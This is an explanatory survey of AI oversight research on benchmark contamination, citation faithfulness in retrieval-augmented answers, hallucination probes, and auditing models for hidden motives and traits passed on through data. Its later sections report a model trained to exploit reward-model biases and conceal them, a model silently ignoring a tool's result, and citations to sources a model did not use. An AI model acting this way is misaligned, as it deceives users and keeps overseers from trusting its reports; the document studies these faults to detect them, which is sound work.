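A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a high score means less if the model saw the answers in training. Developers call this contamination. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, measured it with a compressed index that takes up less than half as much space as the text itself. They cut each question into overlapping fragments of 50 characters, starting a new fragment at each word, and calculated

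share found = fragments that occur in the training data / all fragments

A question counted as contaminated if at least 80% of its fragments occurred somewhere in the data. For example, a question with 30 fragments, 25 of which occur in the data, counts as contaminated because 25 is 83% of 30. The table gives the percentage of contaminated questions in three collections of text used to train language models or to build their training data.

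| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM (to 2022) | Web crawl of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Of the contaminated questions in DCLM, 83% appeared with the correct answer, in the same form as in the benchmark, and another 11% appeared without the answer. The figure for SQuAD is less concerning than it looks, because for reading tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passages and not the questions about them. The training data may include a passage without the test's questions.

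Exact matching can also miss most benchmark contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a newer model in the OLMo family, for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that differ from a test question in wording but teach a model how to solve it. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does exactly that.

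Researchers compared texts by meaning to find likely duplicates, then had a language model judge each pair. Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The researchers searched only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true share for CodeForces may be higher. But the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs in a hand-checked sample. At that rate, checking 100 pairs for a problem would almost always produce at least one false duplicate, so the results depend heavily on a second check by a stronger model.

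None of the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried, including reconstructions of the ones behind GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Even exact copies can remain if nobody searches the data that contains them. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's developers concentrated on removing test questions from midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data for a later stage. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

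### The effect on a score

Finding test questions in the data doesn't show how much they raised the score. Spiesberger and colleagues measured this effect with MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles with no duplicates in the data they searched. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworked versions of half the puzzles, four per puzzle. That frequency matched their estimate of how often duplicates of a given test question occur naturally. On the other half of the puzzles, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models fine-tuned without the reworked puzzles. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model fine-tuned without them got worse during training.

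Contamination can raise a model's accuracy about as much on questions that don't appear in the training data as on questions that do, so an overseer who compares the two can miss even a large effect. In an experiment that used more reworked puzzles, Olmo 3's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.5% on the half of the puzzles it had seen in altered form and to 87.9% on the half it hadn't.

Whether to call such a gain contamination or learning depends partly on the definition. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalization if it doesn't carry over to related tests. The gain on MuSR didn't carry over, but Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on the related test, so an improvement would have been hard to see. Training on reworked MBPP tasks raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning.

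Checking for internal signs of recall would probably miss this kind of gain too. A model trained on reworked puzzles may still work through the steps of a new one, in which case a classifier like *RADAR* would have no recall to detect. The curvature edit could instead suggest memorization where there was none. It lowers arithmetic scores in general, so a drop on GSM8K after the edit wouldn't show that the questions were in the model's training data.

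### Open and closed training data

If the training data are open, an overseer should search them before examining the model's internals. An exact search is quick, and anyone can check its results. A search by meaning takes more work and relies on a judge that makes mistakes, but it is the only one of these methods that finds reworded copies. To measure how much the copies raised a score, a developer still has to train a model without them, which is usually practical only for fine-tuning data or small models.

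If a model's weights are available but its training data are not, internal signs of memorization can help to pick out answers to inspect more closely. These signs are too weak to support an accusation, because *RADAR* and Hong and colleagues' direction were tested without checking whether the models had seen the questions in training.

Some tests for memorized text need neither the training data nor the model's weights. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, found that a model's written reasoning can hide that it has memorized an answer. Their test removes the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. A model that still gets hard problems right may have learned a shortcut from the question to the answer. They report that the test detected both exact and paraphrased contamination, in models already known to be contaminated and in models they contaminated themselves.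 A capable model might also solve an easier problem without writing anything down, so an overseer should run the same test on new problems of similar difficulty.

New problems are also the best protection against semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continually replacing a benchmark's questions and reporting each score next to one from a related test. If a model does much better on a well-known benchmark than on equally difficult questions written after its training ended, the overseer has good reason to discount the benchmark score, even without finding any copied questions.

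## Detecting claims without support

A model may state a wrong dose because it guessed, rather than because it lied or copied the dose from somewhere. To catch such claims, an overseer can check the sources the model cites or look in its activations for signs of knowledge of the subject. A claim may pass one of these checks and fail the other.

### How an answer gets its citations

A retrieval system searches for passages that match the user's question and numbers them in the prompt so that the model can refer to them as it writes. For example, Wallat and colleagues split Wikipedia into 100-token passages, fetched 30 for each question with BM25, reranked them with a second method and gave the model the top five.

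*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes systems that look for sources only after the model has written the whole answer. These sources can't have led to the answer, but they may help a reader check it. A reference that the model writes along with the answer could point to a passage the model used, but nothing in the process guarantees this.

### Citation precision and recall

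The usual measures of citation quality are citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim next to them, and citation recall, the share of claims with at least one supporting citation. The table applies both measures to an invented four-sentence answer. Source A is the FDA's page, source B is a report on the change to Tylenol's label, and source C is a leaflet about ibuprofen.

| Sentence | Sources cited | Sources that support it |
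|---|---|---|
| Adults may take up to 4,000 mg in 24 hours. | A | A |
| An overdose can cause liver failure. | A, C | A |
| In 2011 the maker of Tylenol lowered the limit on one of its labels. | B | B |
| The drug starts to work within 20 minutes. | C | None |

Three of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 60%. Three of the four sentences have a supporting citation, so recall is 75%. If the model had never cited the ibuprofen leaflet, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 75% because the last sentence would have no source.

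Both measures treat every citation or claim as equally important. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The model attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which added nothing useful, and none to the answer, "three months".

### Support without use

Neither measure shows citation faithfulness, which is whether the model relied on the source it cites. A model could write the 4,000 mg limit from memory and cite the FDA's page only because the page gives the same number. If the FDA lowered the limit to 3,000 mg, a model that relied on the page would change its answer, but a model that relied on memory might still give 4,000 mg and cite the page for it.

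In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how activations inside Llama-3.1-8B lead it to cite. They asked the model each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one of the same form. They then copied selected activations from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the likelihood of the model opening a citation relative to ending the sentence.

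The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. Both runs used the same question, yet copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The model's representation of its own answer had less effect than the researchers expected. They conclude that the model can produce a citation through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. They identified this mechanism on short documents with a single fact, so it may differ for long web pages.

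### Removing sentences from the prompt

A more direct test of whether a model used a source is to remove the source and see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences from the prompt and record the probability of the original answer each time. They then fit a formula that predicts this probability from the sentences that remain:

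log-odds of the answer ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, and *w*₁ is the sentence's score. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They suit this kind of formula because they have no upper or lower limit. A penalty pushes most scores to zero, since a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

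Removing random sets of sentences has an advantage over removing one sentence at a time. In the invented figures below, two sentences in the prompt give the 4,000 mg limit.

| Sentences present | Probability of "4,000 mg" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Only the first | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Only the second | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Neither | 0.30 | −0.85 |

The average log-odds are 2.85 with the first sentence and 0.95 without it, so the formula gives it a score of 1.9 before the penalty. Removing only that sentence lowers the log-odds by 0.19, which makes it look almost irrelevant.

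With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods, such as comparing meanings or measuring the model's attention, at predicting how removing text would affect two small models. It can also find a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting text would miss because the sentence doesn't support the claim. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the prompt and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

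### Changing a fact in the source

Removing a source is less informative when the model can answer from memory, because it can give the same answer without the source. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) therefore changed the source instead of removing it. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They could then tell whether the model had used the passages, in which case it gave the false number, or had relied on memory and repeated the original.

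When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered "June 29, 1967". When they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it still answered 1037 and cited two of the passages as support. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from the model's memory rather than from the passages. The four largest models cited passages for 89% to 100% of these claims, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

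ContextCite could not distinguish the two kinds of claim. Its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.507, and removing one passage at a time scored 0.541. Abbas and colleagues suggest that removing a passage weakens the support for every possible answer at once, while changing a fact forces the model to choose between two answers.

The share of claims from memory also depends on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one and 16.3% when the false date was 120 to 200 years away. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, and a model that does so might still have used the passage if the date had been right. The smaller changes therefore give the better estimate.

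Small oversights can inflate the rate too. At first, the researchers edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the original date in a heading and seem to remember it. Correcting the titles, and dropping questions that contained the date, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

### Rates of unfaithful citation

| Change to the sources | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
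| Words from the answer pasted into a random passage | Command R+ | 12% of citations moved to it |
| Words pasted into a relevant passage that the model had not cited | Command R+ | 57% moved |
| The same, with tighter controls | Qwen2.5-7B | 3–15% moved |
| A number replaced in every passage | Qwen2.5, five sizes | 1–13% of claims came from memory |
| A number replaced in every passage | Llama-3.1-8B | 16% came from memory |

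The first two results come from Wallat and colleagues, the third from Khan and Bhuyan, and the last two from Abbas and colleagues. Pasted words test whether a citation can move to a passage that did not inform the answer, while a replaced number tests whether the answer came from the passages at all. Abbas and colleagues note that the 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke the fault, so it is not an estimate of how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

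Khan and Bhuyan note that the pasting test can be interpreted another way. After the words are pasted into the passage, a model that cites it may just be following an instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this happened.

Rewarding models for correct answers doesn't seem to make them cite more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. Given the same passages, none cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did about 3 percentage points worse on questions about web text. The agents' rewards depended mainly on the final answer, so wrong citations were not penalized. The agents could not run their own searches in this experiment, and the result might have been different if they had.

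Automatic support checkers don't reveal unfaithful citations either. Abbas and colleagues tried a standard one, a small model that judges whether one text implies another. Its AUROC for identifying claims written from memory was close to 0.5, or chance level, on all six models tested. They attribute this to the tested models choosing citations that agree with what they have written, which in ordinary use would make even a perfect checker fail.

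But this explanation doesn't fit the experiment well, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory matched the number in the passage it cited, so a good checker should have rejected them all. This suggests the checker is poor at detecting a changed number, which is a serious weakness in a tool for checking drug doses.

### Audits of deployed assistants

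Outsiders usually can't edit the pages that a commercial assistant reads, so audits mostly measure whether sources support what the assistant writes. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found that sources fully supported only about half of the sentences written by AI search engines, though assistants have changed a great deal since then.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, a system for checking whether cited sources support medical answers. It uses a language model to write questions from medical texts, asks assistants for short answers with links, then splits each answer into separate medical facts and compares them with the linked pages. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, even models with retrieval sometimes gave working links to sources that did not fully support their answers.

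Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit in *Verified Misguidance*. They asked ten models with web search 11,200 real questions from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. They judged that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented the page, with rates for individual models ranging from 12.3% to 44.9%. In most of these cases, the page did not contain the claim at all.

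They also rated whether each type of source suited the subject, so that a personal blog might be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. The models that were best on one measure were often poor on the other:

| Model | Citations that misrepresent the page | Citations to an unsuitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A language model judged every citation, though it agreed well with human judges on samples. The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the linked pages, and the missing ones were often forum pages. Some of the 30.6% could be pages whose text the crawler captured only in part.

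Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, report a much lower figure for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model. When they asked it about facts that had changed after its training, only 2.6% of its answers contradicted a page it cited. The figure is lower partly because they counted only contradictions, while Seo and colleagues also counted claims that the page did not contain.

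Walters and colleagues also recorded what the model read. In 53.6% of its searches, Luna opened no page and answered from the short extracts in the search results. In one case it cited an old article on PayPal's site to confirm that Alex Chriss was the company's head, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over.

In a separate test on Luna and six configurations of open models, answers based only on extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Models may open fewer pages for some kinds of question, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that reading helps. But when the researchers put the right page in the prompt for 50 claims about sport, one model went from endorsing 14 outdated claims to endorsing none.

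AI assistants have also had problems with sources when answering questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious problems with sources in 31%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. All four companies have released newer models since.

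Results for deep-research tools, which run many searches and write long reports, depend strongly on the measure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports scores of 78% for OpenAI's tool and 94% for Claude with search on a benchmark that checks whether the page at each link supports the claim. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of only 40 to 80%, and found that 97.5% of the statements from Perplexity's tool were not supported by the tool's sources. Citation accuracy is a form of precision, while the share of unsupported statements is closer to the opposite of recall. A report with a few good citations and many uncited statements would have high citation accuracy even though most of its statements were unsupported.

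### References that do not exist

Early versions of ChatGPT had no search tool and often produced broken links or made-up titles. Invented references are easier to detect than unfaithful ones, because anyone can check whether a reference exists, but they have become more common in published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025.

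*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a *Lancet* study of biomedical papers found an invented reference in about one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

Expert reviewers don't reliably catch invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. They appeared in at least 53 papers, about 1% of the total, and three to five experts had reviewed each paper. People also make such errors, so these counts don't prove that a model invented any particular reference, but the rise in invented references followed the wide adoption of language models.

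### Known and unknown names

A model can answer without citing sources, so researchers have looked for signs of knowledge in its activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find directions that indicate whether a model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

Steering along these directions changed whether the chat model refused to answer, even though the SAEs were trained on the base model, before its fine-tuning for chat. This suggests that chat fine-tuning made use of a mechanism the base model already had. The directions also disrupted later parts of the model that normally carry facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer.

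If the same mechanism applies to drugs, strengthening the signal for an unknown name could make a model decline to give a dose for acetaminophen, and suppressing that signal could make the model invent a dose for a drug that doesn't exist.

A model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about the thing it names. For example, it could recognize acetaminophen from thousands of pages and still have to guess how the dose changes for someone with liver disease. The signal for a known name would not show that the model was guessing.

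### Probes for invented details

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses probes to look for invented details more directly. The probes score each name in a long answer as supported or invented while the model is still writing. They are trained on about 25,000 answers from several models, so each probe reads its own model's activations on text that other models wrote. It may therefore partly learn how invented text looks to a reader. The held-out tests use medical questions and mathematics problems. The latter have no names to check, so the whole solution gets the score of its most suspicious token.

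Finding the exact place where a model starts inventing can be hard. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), linear probes on activations had an AUROC of only 0.543 to 0.574 for individual tokens. A method that doesn't use activations reached 0.770 to 0.833, and adding activations made it worse. Trying every layer of a Llama model did not solve the problem. Another study had reported an AUROC of about 0.87 for whole responses, so a probe may be able to detect that an answer contains an invention without locating it.

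*PARALLAX* (2026) identifies a flaw in one test design that compares the activations just before and just after the answer. The activation from before the answer already contained information about the answer's text, so the probe could score well without detecting any uncertainty. In real use, an overseer wants the warning before the model commits to an answer.

### Memory against the page

Activations can also show that a source and a competing answer are both influencing the model. Walters and colleagues used prompts about football players who had changed clubs. Each prompt stated the old club as a fact, then added the player's current Wikipedia page, which named the new one. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into scores for the two clubs.

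When Qwen3-8B gave the wrong answer, the new club was often ahead early in the upper layers, and the old one overtook it near the end. The page had influenced the model even though the final answer didn't reflect it. But the prompt also contained the old club, so this was not purely a comparison between the model's memory and a source. The researchers also didn't edit the activations to test which of them caused the final answer.

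### Four combinations of evidence

An overseer who can check both the cited source and the activations may find any of four combinations.

| | The activations signal knowledge | The activations do not signal knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports the claim** | The model may have used the source, its memory or both | The model probably read the claim in the source, or guessed and found a source that agrees |
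| **The source does not support the claim** | The model may know the fact but cite the wrong page, or may have learned a falsehood | The model probably guessed |

When the model gives 4,000 mg and cites the FDA's page, it passes both checks, but they don't show whether it took the figure from the page or from memory. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it still followed the edited passages for 191 of them. The fact that a model knows something is therefore weak evidence that it answered from memory.

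If a regulator changed a limit last month, a model with search could report the new figure correctly even though its activations showed no prior knowledge of it. Retrieval is meant to supply facts the model doesn't know, so an overseer who rejected every answer without an internal signal of knowledge would lose many of the most useful ones.

A citation to a real page can hide a guess if the page doesn't support the claim. Suppose a user asks for the dose of a rare drug, and the model makes one up and links to a regulator's page that describes the drug but gives no dose. The answer would pass a check that the link works, and it might also pass a support checker that often misses unsupported numbers. The model's activations could reveal that it lacks information about the drug.

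The overseer may need to ask the question again without the retrieved page to tell whether a claim came from the page or from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues found that once the passages were in the prompt, the model's confidence in a value was useless for making this distinction. Comparing its confidence with and without the passages worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79, but at most 45% of the claims they flagged as coming from memory actually did. They measured output probabilities, so a probe on the activations might do better.

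Internal signals may not reveal a falsehood that a model learned as true. Sutradhar and Roger's models showed no more internal doubt about planted falsehoods than about true facts. If a developer trained a model in the same way on a wrong limit for acetaminophen, it would probably show a signal of knowledge, and a probe for guesses would have nothing to detect. Checking the answer against the FDA's page would expose the error, but if the answer were checked against a page that repeated the wrong limit, it would pass both checks.

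## Tracing a hidden fault to its cause in an audit

An overseer can catch a wrong drug dose by checking the label, but some faults appear only as dozens of odd habits with a single hidden cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have come closest so far to directly comparing training data and internal concepts as ways to find such a cause. They had an AI agent investigate a model with a planted motive, varied the agent's access to the model's training data and activations, and counted how often the agent found the motive.

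### A model taught to please its grader

The test model is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and others built for an earlier auditing experiment. Its fault concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning in place of human judges. If a reward model is biased, for example by scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, a chatbot can get more reward by exploiting the bias than by helping its users.

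The researchers planted the fault in two stages. They first trained the model on text that included synthetic documents about a nonexistent research paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, ranging from harmless ones, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as scoring answers lower when they send users to a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. Its hidden motive is to do whatever it believes a reward model will score highly.

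The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the earlier experiment. In each run, it questioned the model, formed hypotheses, tested them and submitted a report. Depending on the condition, it could also search the training data, look up sparse features or read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the activations. It had to name the root cause and list as many of the resulting habits as it could.

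To win, the auditor had to establish that the model had learned about its biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list its habits. The auditor could name the Oxford study, find training documents that describe the biases, or show that the model internally represented its own behaviour as a reward-model bias. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grading instructions until its grades agreed with theirs, and then used the same instructions for every run.

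The researchers also added a clause to the grader's instructions to credit evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier version gave it too little weight. This is reasonable because an auditor without the training data can't produce an incriminating document, but the clause favours the kind of evidence their own new tool provides. They also tuned the instructions on the same 22 reports they used to check them, so the grader may agree with people less often on other reports.

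### Win rates with and without training data

Anthropic gives the win rates for auditors without any training data. The other results in the table are comparisons between conditions.

| Training data the auditor could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| Pretraining data only | Plain search did well | No improvement |
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data | Worse than with pretraining data only | Better than without an NLA |

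When the auditor succeeded without training data, it typically did so by getting the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then running the NLA across the response. Some of the resulting descriptions referred to the habit as a case of "known reward model biases". These references were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything.

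The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. It mainly helped the auditor connect a habit with the motive behind it. Even so, the auditor failed to find the motive in at least 85% of these runs. An overseer would need five or six independent runs for a better than even chance that the auditor found the motive in at least one, and would still have to work out which report was right, because no grader in a real audit knows the answer in advance.

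With only the pretraining data, the auditor often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The researchers say the NLA was almost a distraction from this strategy. The auditor was less successful when it also had the later training data, because it seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages and mostly searched there. That data taught the model its habits, but the documents that explained them were in the pretraining data. Instructing the auditor to search every stage might fix this.

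Search was also unusually easy here, because the Oxford documents describe the biases outright and an obvious search term finds them. The experiment doesn't show how well influence functions would have worked. An influence ranking doesn't need a search term, so it might have led the auditor to the documents even without the idea of looking for reward models, but it could also have returned mostly chocolate recipes.

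Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, to compare auditing tools. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. Tools that read activations sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. This is compatible with the NLA result, because conversation may be enough to reveal a strange habit but not its cause.

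### Reading the motive or remembering it

The NLA's training text did not include the Oxford documents, but its describer started as a copy of the test model, which had learned from them. The describer could therefore have mentioned reward-model bias even if the activation contained nothing about it.

The researchers tried the NLA on nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. As the NLA trained, its descriptions generally mentioned reward-model bias more often, and some named the Oxford study. These mentions also spiked about halfway through training, and the researchers could not explain why.

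The NLA's descriptions changed with the layer, which is better evidence that it was reading the activations. For the audit, it read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases, but not reward models. If the NLA had relied on memory alone, the choice of layer would probably have mattered less. Because the layer matters, an auditor who picks the wrong one could miss the motive, and in a real audit there may be no earlier work to suggest the right one.

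### Sparse autoencoders as a search tool

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on generic text did not reliably improve the auditor's win rate, whether or not the auditor also had access to the training data. This SAE had no feature for the motive.

An earlier experiment by Trenton Bricken and colleagues had seemed more encouraging. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which introduced their automated auditors, included the same model among its tests. The auditor could find the motive when it had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training text left out the Oxford documents.

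Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the successful SAE may have worked as a complicated form of semantic search. An SAE trained on many documents about reward-model bias is likely to learn a feature for that subject, and the Oxford documents may well be the texts that activate it most. An auditor that looks up those texts finds the passage that reveals the fault, much as it would by searching for "reward model".

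The feature could still show that the concept is active when the model writes a recipe, which a text search can't do. But if an SAE finds a fault only when its training data includes documents about the fault, an overseer needs those documents in the data beforehand. Someone who has the data could search it directly with far less computation.

The result also makes it harder to treat SAEs as an independent check on the training data. If a search and an SAE feature both lead to the Oxford paper, the auditor may have found the same documents twice. The NLA result is somewhat stronger evidence because the auditor didn't need access to the documents, although the describer had learned from them.

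### English questions with Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to users who had written only in English. This case shows how an investigator can use activations to find a fault in real training data.

According to the NLA's descriptions, the model represented the user as someone who was probably not a native English speaker and whose first language was "really" Russian. One of the prompts mentioned vodka, which could have explained the Russian answer, but the descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

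The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They counted the languages named in the NLA's descriptions as each conversation went on. The language of the eventual answer appeared consistently, long before the model began to write in it. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the NLA was not just naming languages at random.

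The model seemed to be checking prompts for subtle signs of the user's native language, often when they contained no plausible clue. The researchers guessed that some fine-tuning examples were malformed, perhaps because someone had translated a Russian user's prompt into English but mistakenly left the response in Russian. A model trained on enough such pairs would learn to answer some English prompts in Russian, and any trace of the original language in the translation would help it predict which ones. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

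Anthropic calls this data the cause of the switching. The match is good evidence, since the researchers predicted a specific, unusual defect before finding it. Retraining the model without the malformed pairs would be a stronger test, because some other part of the training could have contributed to the behaviour.

An engineer might also have found these pairs without an NLA, because the behaviour itself suggests searching for examples with an English prompt and a response in another language. But the NLA's descriptions gave a reason to look for translated prompts in particular, and to rule out the mention of vodka as the cause. The descriptions also appeared without anyone asking about the user's native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes them better evidence than an answer to a direct question, which could be a plausible guess.

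### A cause within a single conversation

Some faults have an immediate cause that an auditor can find without the training data. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, auditors noticed that it sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

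The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

They checked this explanation with an attribution graph, a map of the estimated effects of sparse features on an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. It affected the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. SAEs therefore helped check a specific hypothesis, though they had not helped the auditor find the hidden motive. The graph supports the account of the calculation better than it supports the claim that the model lacked intent.

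A training example might explain why the model tends to rely on its own arithmetic over a tool's, but it could not show that the model had already calculated 491 in this conversation. A developer would probably need to examine both the training data and the model's internal concepts to prevent the fault in future models.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Reading the training data works poorly when the data don't mention the trait they teach. The clearest example is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) sets out the usual experiment:

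1. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love cats."
2. They have the teacher write something unrelated, usually sequences of numbers, and filter out any visible reference to the trait.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of these outputs.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it gives the teacher's answer.

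The student never receives the instruction about cats, yet it can become more likely to choose them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives examples of the training text, "845, 778, 982", and of what a student may write afterwards, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in an open Qwen model. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits can pass through code and written reasoning too.

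A keyword search for "cat" would find nothing in this data. An influence function could score some of the sequences highly, but an overseer who read them would see only numbers. A record of which model wrote the data, and with what instructions, would be much more useful, so developers who train on other models' output have a good reason to keep one, even for text that looks harmless.

Testing a student model for its teacher's trait isn't always enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how training a student on data from a teacher with one trait changes the probability of many different answers. Training on data from a teacher whose favourite colour is emerald may raise the probability of another answer more than that of emerald. An auditor who knew the teacher had been instructed to prefer emerald could still miss the change by asking only about emerald.

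Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If so, developers who train all the weights have less to worry about. The results on OpenAI's models can't settle this, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) extends the experiments to base models, but it also fine-tunes the students with LoRA.

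Most of these experiments also give the teacher its trait by instructing it or steering its activations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* notes an earlier finding that students show less of the trait when the teacher acquired it by fine-tuning. A fine-tuned teacher is closer to the case of a developer unknowingly generating data with a faulty model, so the usual experiments may overstate the risk.

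Auditors can look in a model's activations for traits that the data don't reveal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* takes the difference between the average activations of the teachers and of the original model, then measures how far the student has moved in that direction. To use this method, an auditor must already have a suspected teacher. An NLA might describe the change in the student without one. Earlier experiments recovered secret words from fine-tuned models this way, but finding a trait passed on through numbers is a different task.

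### Conclusions drawn from many documents

A model can also learn something that no single document states. Suppose the Oxford documents did not exist, but the training data included thousands of recipes with scores from a reward model. If recipes with chocolate scored slightly higher on average, a model might learn this bias from the pattern. A search for "reward model bias" would find nothing, and each recipe might have an influence score near zero.

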